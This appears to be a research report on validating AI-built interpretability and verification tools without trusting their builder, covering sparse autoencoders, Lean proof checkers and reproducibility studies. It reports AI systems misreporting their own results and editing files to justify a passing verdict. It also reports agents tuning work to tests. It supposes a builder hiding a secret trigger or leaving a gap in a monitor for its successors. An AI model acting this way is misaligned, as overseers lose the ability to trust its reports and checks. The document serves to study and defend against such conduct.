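# Validating AI-built interpretability and verification tools without trusting their builder

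## What has to be checked when an AI builds the tool

AI systems now write tools that check whether a language model conceals something, whether a program has faults, or whether a mathematical proof holds. Someone who receives such a tool usually has a program that runs, a report by the AI system that wrote it, and thousands of lines of code that nobody has read from end to end. A mistake in the tool carries over to everything the tool has approved. In this report, the builder is the AI system that designed or wrote the tool, and the tool under test is the one whose correctness is in question. Methods for finding out whether the tool works without relying on the builder's claims come from software testing, cryptography, formal logic and AI research.

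### Interpretability methods, proof checkers and testing tools

An interpretability method is a procedure for working out what happens inside a neural network. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and nobody knows in advance what they mean. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions among the activations that correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in Portuguese.

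One common instrument for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, slightly simplified, the SAE takes an activation vector h, computes a nonnegative number z for each entry in its list, and rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

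where each d is the direction that belongs to an entry, b is a fixed offset, and almost all the z are zero. An entry in the list is a latent. It fires on an input when its z is above zero and otherwise stays silent. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes, training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the z, which keeps most latents silent. Lists can be very long: Tan and colleagues worked with 131,072 latents for a single layer of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT.

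That training objective does not refer to meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an SAE may rebuild activations accurately without capturing the computation the model performs. Other interpretability methods look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues divide both kinds of work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and then testing whether the descriptions are correct. An AI system can automate every step, including the testing, but then the evidence for the tool comes from the same source as the tool.

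A proof checker decides whether a formal proof is valid. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with an exact language for statements and proofs. Lean is a widely used one. Whether a person or an AI system found the proof, it ends up as a proof term, a complete formal object that a comparatively small program, the kernel, accepts or rejects. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, where one party does the hard work and another only has to confirm it. Lean can export proofs as files, so other people can write their own kernels and run them on the same proofs.

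A testing tool runs a program and looks for faults. For example, a script might run random files through a compression program, decompress the results, and list every file that has changed.

### AI systems as builders in 2026

AI systems already do much of this building. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of agents that form hypotheses about how a model works internally, test them with a library of 32 established methods, check the results and revise. These agents do interpretability research more than they invent tools for it, but Claude, Anthropic's model, has designed a new SAE encoder, as *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes. In proof checking, an agent working through Claude Code wrote an entire Lean kernel, vow-lean-kernel, in a young programming language called Vow. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in the talk *Lean*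 that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, got the translation to pass its test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

These systems seem to be worse at judging evidence than at producing code. Tan and colleagues gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks, each of which was to find the SAE latent that best matched a given concept. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, against 85.56 for reference latents curated by human experts. The best score for distinguishing texts about the concept from confusable ones was 92.91, against 98.92 for the experts' latents. The best score for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations and checking whether the model's output moves toward the concept, was 31.47, against 57.75. The agents often designed sensible experiments and then misread the measurements.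 The benchmark tests how well agents use an SAE, not how well they build one, but a builder that misreads experiments may also misreport how well its own tool did.

### What a verdict rests on

Testing a tool requires a test oracle, which is any way of deciding whether the tool's output on a given input is right. For the compression script, the oracle is the original file. For a proof checker, it can be a collection of proofs that experts have already judged valid or invalid. An oracle is harder to find for an interpretability tool such as an SAE, because someone who already knew what each latent in a large model represented would have little need for the SAE. The tester therefore often has to create the ground truth, meaning the right answer known independently of the tool, before testing can start.

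Every check also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the check's verdict to be right. It is hard to decide what belongs in it. In a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one user asked how many lines of code people really have to trust, and first had to decide which borderline cases to count. The user included the code that lists the axioms behind a proof but excluded the editor extension, although a bug in the extension could mislead someone about what Lean had accepted. Residual trust is what a person must still take on trust after a tool has passed a check, and it includes at least that check's trusted base.

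Checking one output of a tool shows only that this output is correct. If someone decompresses an archive and finds that it matches the original, that file is safe, but the compressor may still fail on others. This may be enough if each output gets its own quick check. The alternative is to verify the tool itself, once. *Formally verified 3D CSG*, by a programmer who posts as permute, does this for a program that computes the intersection of three-dimensional shapes. An AI system wrote more than 1,000 lines of intricate code together with a proof, and a reviewer only has to read the 93 lines that specify what a correct result is, then run Lean's checker. The proof covers every pair of shapes, but the reviewer still has to trust those 93 lines and Lean.

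A tool can falsely accept something bad, such as an invalid proof, a faulty program or a model with a hidden defect, or falsely reject something good. False rejections waste effort, and testers who see too many of them start to ignore the tool, but they get noticed because whoever wrote the rejected proof will investigate. A false acceptance gives nobody a reason to investigate. In Lean, one false acceptance can also lead to others, because a kernel that accepts a proof of a contradiction will accept a proof of any statement.

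The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs about three dozen Lean checkers on the same tests, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject. Checkers may decline a test without penalty. The site's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes this AI-written checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". A sound checker never accepts a false claim. Of 97 invalid proofs, vow-lean-kernel rejected 84, declined 11 and accepted 2. Of 150 valid proofs, it accepted 116, declined 33 and rejected 1. The description may have been written in good faith, but the two invalid proofs the checker accepted refute it.

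Barez and colleagues likewise consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence in automated interpretability. The ranking is less clear-cut there, though, because a false alarm may lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a harmless model.

### Three kinds of builder

How far a passed test can be trusted depends on what the builder was trying to do when it wrote the tool. A careless builder tries to make a working tool but makes mistakes. For example, the researcher who left Claude to improve SAEs reports that one experiment tested nothing because of a bug, and Claude confidently declared that the idea did not work. When the researcher suggested checking whether the code was running, Claude found the mistake and repeated the experiment.

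A builder can tune its tool to the test without intending any harm. If it tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best, the tool may end up working better on the test than on anything else. The same researcher suspected that this explained part of Claude's success, since all the scores came from one synthetic benchmark.

An AI might also deliberately build a faulty tool. For example, a model assigned to write the monitor for its own successors could leave a gap in it. Proof checking already has to guard against bad intent, although there the adversary writes the proof, not the checker. In its July 2026 release notes, Lean (2026) recommends a separate procedure for "possibly dishonest proofs", using a program called comparator. Six days later, Lean announced a kernel bug that an attacker could exploit even through comparator. A second, separately written checker did not have this bug,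 but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the second checker. Agreement between two checkers is therefore good evidence against an accidental error, but weaker evidence against a proof written to fool both.

A test that exposes a careless builder's errors can miss those of a builder that tunes its tool to the test or wants the tool to be wrong. Suppose a tool errs on one input in a hundred, at random. The probability that three hundred randomly drawn tests all miss the errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those in later use. Tuning undermines that assumption because it lowers the error rate on the kind of input in the test and may leave the rate elsewhere unchanged, or raise it. A builder that wants the tool to be wrong can make it err only on inputs that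 carry a secret mark. If the mark is a particular 64-bit string in a fixed place, a random input matches it about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it, as three hundred would, but anyone who knows the mark can add it to an input and trigger the error.

Tests the builder has never seen are a reasonable defense against tuning, but they do almost nothing about the mark. Guarding against the mark requires a check that covers every possible input or one that examines each output as it appears.

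### Using the work of a builder one does not trust

People can still use what an untrusted system produces if they can check it. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a forum post from the days of GPT-4, makes this argument in general terms. A reader can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, by checking the proof. But to know that a chess move is good, one must either trust the player or play well oneself. The post likens this difference to the one in complexity theory between problems in NP, where a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm an answer quickly, and problems in larger classes, where such evidence need not exist.

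The post lists three options for dealing with a neural network's output, which are to verify the output, find grounds to trust the network, or find grounds to trust the training that produced it. It proposes a fourth, in which the opaque network writes a program that people can understand and that program produces the outputs. For example, fine-tuning and trial prompts can make it fairly likely that a language model giving medical advice will never recommend homeopathy, but nobody can try all inputs. If the model instead writes a rule-based program for giving advice, a reader might be able to establish that the program never recommends homeopathy for any input.

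Several replies doubted that understandable programs exist for hard tasks. One argued that intelligence may be too messy, which would make a transparent system much harder to build than an opaque one. The post's author conceded the possibility but answered that strong interpretability would then fail as well, because a full explanation of the network would be an understandable program for the task. The author also made a more limiting concession, that the builder must at least be willing to write the code "without hiding any trojans or backdoors that you are not able to detect". So the argument removes the need for trust only as far as the verification would catch what a dishonest builder might hide, and a quick reading of the code catches little beyond careless mistakes.

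The author said the argument was not made with interpretability tools in mind, and it fits some tools much better than others. A proof kernel is an ordinary program, small enough to study, with an exact standard of correct behaviour. An SAE is a second neural network, and although people can read the code that trained it, its latents themselves need interpreting.

### Assurance that nothing was missed

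Confirming a tool's findings does not show that the tool catches every problem. A tool that misses a third of all problems can still produce a long list of findings that all hold up. This matters because users mostly hope the tool will report that a model has no problems, and that report gives them no finding to check. If a tool finds a backdoor in a model, others can confirm the finding by triggering the backdoor, and if it finds a deception circuit, the circuit is the evidence. But the claim that a model contains no deception circuit is about the whole network, so establishing it takes an exhaustive search or a proof.

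Selection makes this worse. A developer who keeps trying model designs until the tool raises no alarm will end up either with a sound design or, without anyone having planned it, with one whose problems the tool can't detect.

Barez and colleagues call this the partial coverage issue. In their hypothetical case, a team reports that it found no deception circuit after analysing 30 per cent of the model's computations, but the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. Another team examines the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses one with a harmless description. Barez and colleagues ask that claims state their scope, for example that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. Even careful work on tiny networks has failed to explain them completely. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how small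 networks learn group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic). Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

Partial checking still has some value. Requiring an AI builder to submit annotated plans makes deceit riskier, even if an inspector reads only some of them, provided the builder cannot predict which parts will be read. But finding no problems in a partial check does not show that none exist.

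Proof checkers face the same difficulty in principle, since soundness is also a claim about every possible input. But Lean's rules define which proofs are valid, so researchers can at least state a kernel's soundness as a theorem and try to prove it. There is no comparable definition of deception in a model's activations, so nobody can state the theorem that an interpretability tool would have to satisfy.

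## Running the tool and comparing it with its report

A tester can check whether an interpretability tool runs and produces the numbers its builder reported, and much AI-written research fails this check. The check needs no ground truth because the tester compares the results with the builder's own report, so it works even if nobody can define a perfect interpretability tool.

### The procedure

The tester first freezes the tool by recording the exact versions of the code, libraries, model and data, and storing a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Otherwise the builder could change the tool during testing, and the tester would approve a version nobody had tested. The tester should also ask for the random seeds, which make a random procedure repeatable, and for the logs of the runs behind the report. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026),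 a survey of AI systems that do research, 83 per cent of these systems release code but only 38 per cent release seeds and execution traces. With the code alone, an outsider can't tell whether running it produced the reported number.

The tool should then run in a clean environment, with none of the builder's leftover files and no network access beyond what it needs. A clean start exposes anything the builder forgot to supply, and isolation keeps a hostile tool away from the tester's records. Getting a tool to run can take work. *PaperDoctor* (2026) turned experimental claims from 40 papers into plans for rerunning them, and 82 per cent of the plans could not start at first, most often because code or model weights were missing. Testers usually patch the code, but then they are testing a slightly different program from the one they received. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026)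 had four AI models rerun experiments from 36 machine-learning papers, starting from a fixed version of the authors' code. The models changed that code in 113 of 144 sessions. A tester who has to patch a tool should publish the patches with the verdict.

Once the tool runs, the tester compares its behaviour with its description. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, including some on interpretability, and checked each paper against the agent's own code and logs. They found mismatches in 5 per cent of the papers by Codex, 31 per cent of those by Claude Code and 77 per cent of those by Kimi Code. Some papers gave numbers that differed from the result files, and others described components missing from the code. Newer models have since replaced the ones these agents used, so the rates may have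 changed, but a fifteenfold difference between agents is still a reason to check each builder's work separately.

The tester should also read what the tool's tests assert, since a passed test shows only that its assertions held. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) calls an assertion weak if it checks only that something exists, has a certain type or meets a yes-or-no condition, but not what its value is. For example, a test that an SAE returns 131,072 nonnegative numbers would also pass on random nonnegative numbers. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents' tests exercised the right function but often still passed after the benchmark's makers had deliberately broken it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that between 18 and 67 per cent of new test files contained strong checks, depending on the agent. Human developers are not clearly better. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests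 contained an explicit check more often than developers' tests did, and the quality gap between agents' and developers' tests in *Beyond Test Presence* was smaller than its researchers had expected.

Finally, someone who has not seen the report reruns the reported results, because a person who knows the expected number can reach it by an invalid method. Wang and colleagues left the published scores visible to the models, then had an auditing agent examine how the models obtained their own. In one round, Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the original code and produced 869 results within the accepted range. The auditor rejected 173 of them for reasons such as copying a number or measuring a different quantity. In another case, a report gave a projected 206 seconds instead of the measured 32.5 seconds, and both values were within the accepted range. The auditors also missed some invalid results.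 In a sample where human reviewers found 39, Codex missed 8 and Claude missed 15.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how close a rerun must come. A deterministic tool should reproduce its output exactly, but many experiments vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues had five people run each experiment independently. If their results have mean m and standard deviation s, a new result y counts as a match when

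|y − m| ≤ max(3.04 s, 0.01 |m|)

The factor 3.04 comes from a 95 per cent prediction interval for a sixth run, given five earlier ones. For example, if the five runs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a result from about 0.67 to 0.73 counts as a match. By this standard, the four models reproduced between 67.6 and 89.2 per cent of 1,029 results from the original code. The researchers had already excluded results that the human runs could not reproduce.

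### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, automated much of this procedure for interpretability research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is a group of agents built on Claude Code that receives a plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and a final report. Some agents check whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. Others run the code and look for errors. Another agent then repeats the experiments in a fresh session without access to the report, and a separate agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a 5 per cent difference. The system also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new inputs, and whether any new method works on a similar task. Each judgement is a pass or a fail on a checklist.

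The researchers applied MechEvalAgent to 30 outputs. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate known results, ten were agents' work on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were repositories by human researchers. They ran the tool three times on each output, and an item passed only if it passed every time.

Over 90 per cent of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. These figures don't mean that most of the findings were false, because the reproducibility checklist also penalises duplicated code, and agents often fixed their early errors a few blocks later. The most common coherence failure, found in all 20 agent-written outputs, was a missing measure of statistical uncertainty. More worryingly, the code in 23.3 per cent of outputs did not carry out the whole plan, and one report concluded that the evidence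 strongly supported a proposed circuit that retained −4.2 per cent of baseline performance, which is worse than chance. The agent may have been repeating the published finding from memory.

Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Some of the 51 arose because the system and the experts read the checklist differently, especially on what counts as duplicated code, but others are plain faults that the experts missed. The system agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of judgements. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average for two restricted versions, one given only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both marked too many items as failures. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since reading alone can't settle whether code runs, but it shows that an AI reviewer that can't run code is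 a poor substitute for one that can.

One fault the experts missed came from a task about acronyms, in which an agent had to find the circuit that lets a model complete "Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO". The agent reported a logit correlation, a measure based on the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, of 0.66. The replication gave 0.72, a difference of more than 8 per cent, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. A loop in the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while the replicating agent followed the instructions and used the full dataset. Using fewer examples made the circuit look slightly worse, so there is no sign that the original agent was trying to flatter its result. But a reader of the report would have believed that the number described the whole dataset.

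In another output, the validation code checked whether an item was in a list instead of whether the task had been done correctly. Suppose a tool is meant to find the components that resolve pronouns. If the test only checks that each reported component is on the list of the model's components, it will pass whichever ones the tool picks. The report could truthfully say that validation succeeded, so someone would have to examine the code to find the fault.

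The study's evidence is limited because the three human experts were authors of the paper and each output was assessed by only one of them, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, a report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the full task, although it came from translation alone.

The evaluator is itself an AI agent, so anyone who distrusts AI builders has reason to distrust it too. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the researchers restricted its file access and monitored the files with version control. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers read-only access for the same reason. The MechEvalAgent researchers also noticed that their agent tended to avoid negative feedback and sometimes silently altered code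 it was supposed to copy exactly. Even with such precautions, the evaluator's fail verdicts are easier to trust than its passes, because a person can check a specific claim, such as that a loop stops after 20 examples, while a pass gives them nothing so specific to confirm. The evaluator's main advantage is speed. The experts needed 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent typically took under 30 minutes for agents' work and about an hour for human repositories.

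### How reliable agents' interpretability work is

Rerunning an experiment shows whether the numbers are real, but the builder may still have misread them. SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, contains clear examples of such misreading. Its agents search for the SAE latent that best matches a concept. They wrote their own test texts and saw how strongly each latent fired on them, but they could not see the texts used for scoring. Every agent attempted all 20 tasks three times.

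In one attempt to find a latent for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The latent it chose fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese text and 4.50 on the English one, so its own experiment had ruled out its answer. Steering with that latent produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 looked for a latent for clinical symptoms and chose one that fired at 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, which it dismissed as negligible in its report. On a different task, however, Opus 5 carefully rejected a supposed cat latent because it also fired on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". One good experiment by a builder is therefore weak evidence that its next one will be good.

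The gap between agents and experts in this benchmark should be interpreted with some caution, because the benchmark's makers had used the hidden scoring texts to validate most of the expert latents. This gave the experts an advantage in distinguishing those texts. Steering was scored on separate prompts, so this advantage does not obviously explain why the agents fell so far short of the experts at steering.

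Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 circuits, with 163 components in all, from small models trained to follow known programs. The agents had to say what each component did and what task the whole circuit performed. A system called HyVE had them observe a component, propose a hypothesis, and test it by intervening on the component, always in that order. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent could propose another, up to three in total.

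The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. The best model assigned 79 per cent of components to the correct one of five roles; always guessing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Scores for identifying the circuit's task ranged from 25 to 83 per cent. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more difficulty testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When HyVE ran out of attempts, it kept the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so readers of such a system's report should check which explanations passed a test.

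The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without the fixed sequence. Claude Code identified the task in about 77 per cent of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. The execution logs show how it reached its answers, which scoring the answers would not have revealed.

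Success on small artificial models may also be a poor guide to performance on real ones. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying tasks on the artificial circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and stronger models have appeared since, but the reversal is reason not to assume that a score in one setting will hold in another.

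### What a successful rerun leaves open

A tool can run exactly as described and still give wrong answers. One of the repositories that Wang and colleagues examined had a data loader that labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class without raising an error. The original code gave a loss of 8.898, while a repaired version gave 2.288, close to the paper's 2.303. Here, comparing the rerun with the paper is enough to show that something is wrong. But if the paper's own results had come from the faulty loader, the rerun would have matched them.

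The same applies to an SAE with misleading labels for its latents. Anyone can install it, run it and obtain the reported scores, but the labels will still be misleading. Rerunning works best against a careless builder whose report no longer matches its code. It does much less against a builder that has tuned its tool to score well, since the high score is real and will appear again. *Building to the Test* (2026) let coding agents see which of 222 hidden tests they had failed, and found that, in the words of its subtitle, agents deliver "what you check, not what you requested". A builder that wants the tool to be wrong can describe the tool's ordinary behaviour accurately and leave out the secret mark that triggers the error.

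After a successful rerun, the tester must still trust the data, the measure of success, the builder's reading of the results, the machine and any AI evaluator used. To check whether the tool's answers are right, the tester needs cases where the correct answer comes from someone other than the builder.

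## Testing on data with planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, but a tester can build artificial activations from known directions, called planted features, and check whether a tool finds them. The tester also records which planted features went into each activation, and so can check both the directions an SAE learns and the inputs on which each latent fires against known answers.

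### Building the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate each artificial activation a with the equation

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b

Each d is the direction of one planted feature, each c is that feature's strength, and b is a fixed offset. Most of the c are zero in any one activation. An SAE rebuilds activations with a sum of the same form, so these data suit SAEs about as well as any data could.

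The standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A common measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ignoring signs, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Overlap makes features harder to detect, because an activation that contains one feature also weakly matches that feature's neighbours.

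The generator first selects which features fire. Each feature has its own probability of firing, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and about 34 features fire in an average activation. To make some features tend to fire together, as related concepts do in text, the generator draws one random number per feature, some of them correlated. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its probability. Each firing feature then gets a random strength, usually around 4 or 5. Finally, the generator applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does.

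Testing on this kind of data takes little compute. One GPU generates about 300,000 activations a second, and training an SAE on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving the SAE only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

### Scoring the latents

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match the planted ones. A program pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities over the pairs. Suppose the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Pairing them in that order gives similarities of 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9. The reverse pairing gives 0.6 and 0, which average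 0.3, so the MCC is 0.9.

F1 measures whether the latents fire at the right times. The program compares each latent with the planted feature whose direction is most similar to its own. Suppose a latent fires on 50 activations, 40 of which contain the feature, and the feature is present in 60 activations altogether. The latent's precision, which is the share of its firings that were right, is 40/50 = 0.8. Its recall, which is the share of the feature's appearances that it caught, is 40/60 ≈ 0.67. F1 combines the two:

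F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents.

Either score can be perfect when an SAE has missed most of the planted features. If every latent learned the same feature perfectly, the average F1 would be 1. MCC would be lower, because only one latent can be paired with that feature. But neither score counts features that no latent represents, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score 1 on both while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of other SAE metrics, uses such an SAE as a control, made by copying in the first 4,096 planted directions.

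### Good reconstruction without the planted features

On a real model, the easiest thing to measure is how well an SAE rebuilds the activations. The usual score is variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. On planted data, where this can be checked, the score is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. The table gives results for five types of SAE, each with an average of 25 latents firing per activation, from the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*.

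| Type of SAE | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Standard | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but the worst F1, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have selected the SAE whose latents were the least reliable detectors. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation using only the first part of their list of latents, had the best MCC and F1 but the second-worst reconstruction.

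A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has chosen its allotted number of latents. Every choice reduces the remaining error, but when features overlap, a combination of wrong latents can reduce it too. To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while the other SAEs' got worse, but its MCC and F1 fell. Its more flexible way of choosing latents had let it reduce error by combining wrong ones.

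This result depends on the setting. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, repeated the comparison with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature. Matching Pursuit now had an F1 of 0.78, against 0.55 for a Matryoshka SAE. When the researchers adjusted the Matryoshka training to keep more latents in use, its F1 rose to 0.83, which put it ahead again. (They averaged F1 over features instead of latents, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.) Even with 4,096 latents, Matching Pursuit had a higher MCC than the four other types in the table when overlap was greatest. So the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Matching Pursuit SAEs with too few latents can reconstruct well and still be poor detectors. This agrees with an earlier test on the language model Gemma-2-2B, where these SAEs improved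 reconstruction but were worse than ordinary SAEs at picking out concepts.

The gap between reconstruction and recovery also appears on other synthetic data, even when an SAE has a latent for every feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. When some features were far rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of latents that fire on each activation, recovered 43 per cent.

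### Claude's research on SAEs

SynthSAEBench-16k gives a clear score in 20 minutes, which makes it a convenient target for an AI builder. In March 2026, David Chanin, one of the benchmark's two creators, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on it and left it running overnight. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude worked in a loop of what Chanin calls sprints, in each of which it thought of an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin steered Claude lightly by editing a list of ideas in the task file.

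The starting point, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. By morning F1 had reached 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97 and MCC reached 0.84. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained on the right answers, had averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. An SAE is trained without the right answers, and Chanin had not thought one could score that high.

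The final design combined five changes. Two were already options in Chanin's code, and Chanin had hinted at one of them. A third was Chanin's idea. Claude found the other two without being asked, by reading papers and adapting their methods. One, a loss function that gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations, helped only slightly. The other was a new encoder, the part of an SAE that decides which latents fire.

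Claude based the encoder on LISTA, a method from a 2010 paper on approximating sparse coding with a neural network. An ordinary encoder scores every latent in a single pass, so a latent can get a high score merely because it overlaps with a feature that is present. Claude's version makes one correction:

1. Subtract the SAE's fixed offset from the activation and multiply by the encoder's weights, which gives each latent a score.
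2. Keep the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The cut-off applies across a whole batch of activations, so that a chosen number of latents, k, fires on average.
3. Rebuild the activation from the latents that survived, and subtract the result from the original to find the error.
4. Multiply the error by the same encoder weights, and add 0.3 times the result to the scores from step 1.
5. Keep the highest scores again. These are the final values of the latents.

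A small example shows why this can help. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and the activation is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. The scores are 1 and 0.6. If step 2 keeps both latents, the rebuilt activation is (1.36, 0.48), which overshoots by (0.36, 0.48). The correction lowers the first score from 1 to 0.89 and the second from 0.6 to 0.42. The second latent, whose feature is absent, loses 30 per cent of its score, while the first loses only 11 per cent, so the second is more likely to fall below the cut-off in step 5.

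When Claude and Chanin tried more than three rounds of correction, or let training choose the factor instead of fixing it at 0.3, the SAE explained more of the variance but followed the planted features less well. This resembles the Matching Pursuit result. On a real model, where reconstruction is easy to measure but the true features are unknown, the extra rounds would have looked like an improvement.

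The benchmark did not protect Claude from every mistake. In the sprint described earlier, a bug left the new idea untested. A wrongly rejected idea is easy to overlook because the score stays believable and the builder moves on. A quick precaution is to pass the same activation through the old and new versions before training. If a change that should affect the output leaves it identical, the new code is probably not running. Chanin also noticed that Claude kept building on the first ideas that worked and needed prompting to try very different ones.

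Another researcher replied to the post that they had given a group of Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method removes unnecessary latents after training and leaves the training itself unchanged. For each active latent, it takes the reconstruction error, adds back the latent's own contribution, and measures how much of the total lies along the latent's direction. If the amount is below a threshold, the other latents reconstruct the input well enough without this one, so the method sets it to zero. It removed about a third of the active latents. The result shows that 0.97, the score of probes trained on the right answers, was not an upper limit.

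MCC seems to have less room to rise. Chanin trained a set of 4,096 directions using the true strengths of the planted features, as if the encoder were perfect, and got an MCC of only about 0.87. There are fewer latents than features, so each latent can probably reduce reconstruction error by absorbing a little of the features that have no latent of their own. This explains how Claude's SAE could have an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84. Its latents fired at nearly the right times, but their directions were still somewhat off. F1 is the main measure to use for detecting a concept, but MCC matters more for steering a model.

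### Whether the gains carry over to real models

Claude raised two scores on one synthetic dataset, as asked, but it is much less certain that it built a better interpretability tool. Chanin tried the changes on language models using SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on real activations. The encoder with the factor 0.3 seemed to break. With a smaller factor, Chanin could not tell any improvement from noise, and different tests often gave opposite results. Evaluating a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing, so the question stayed open.

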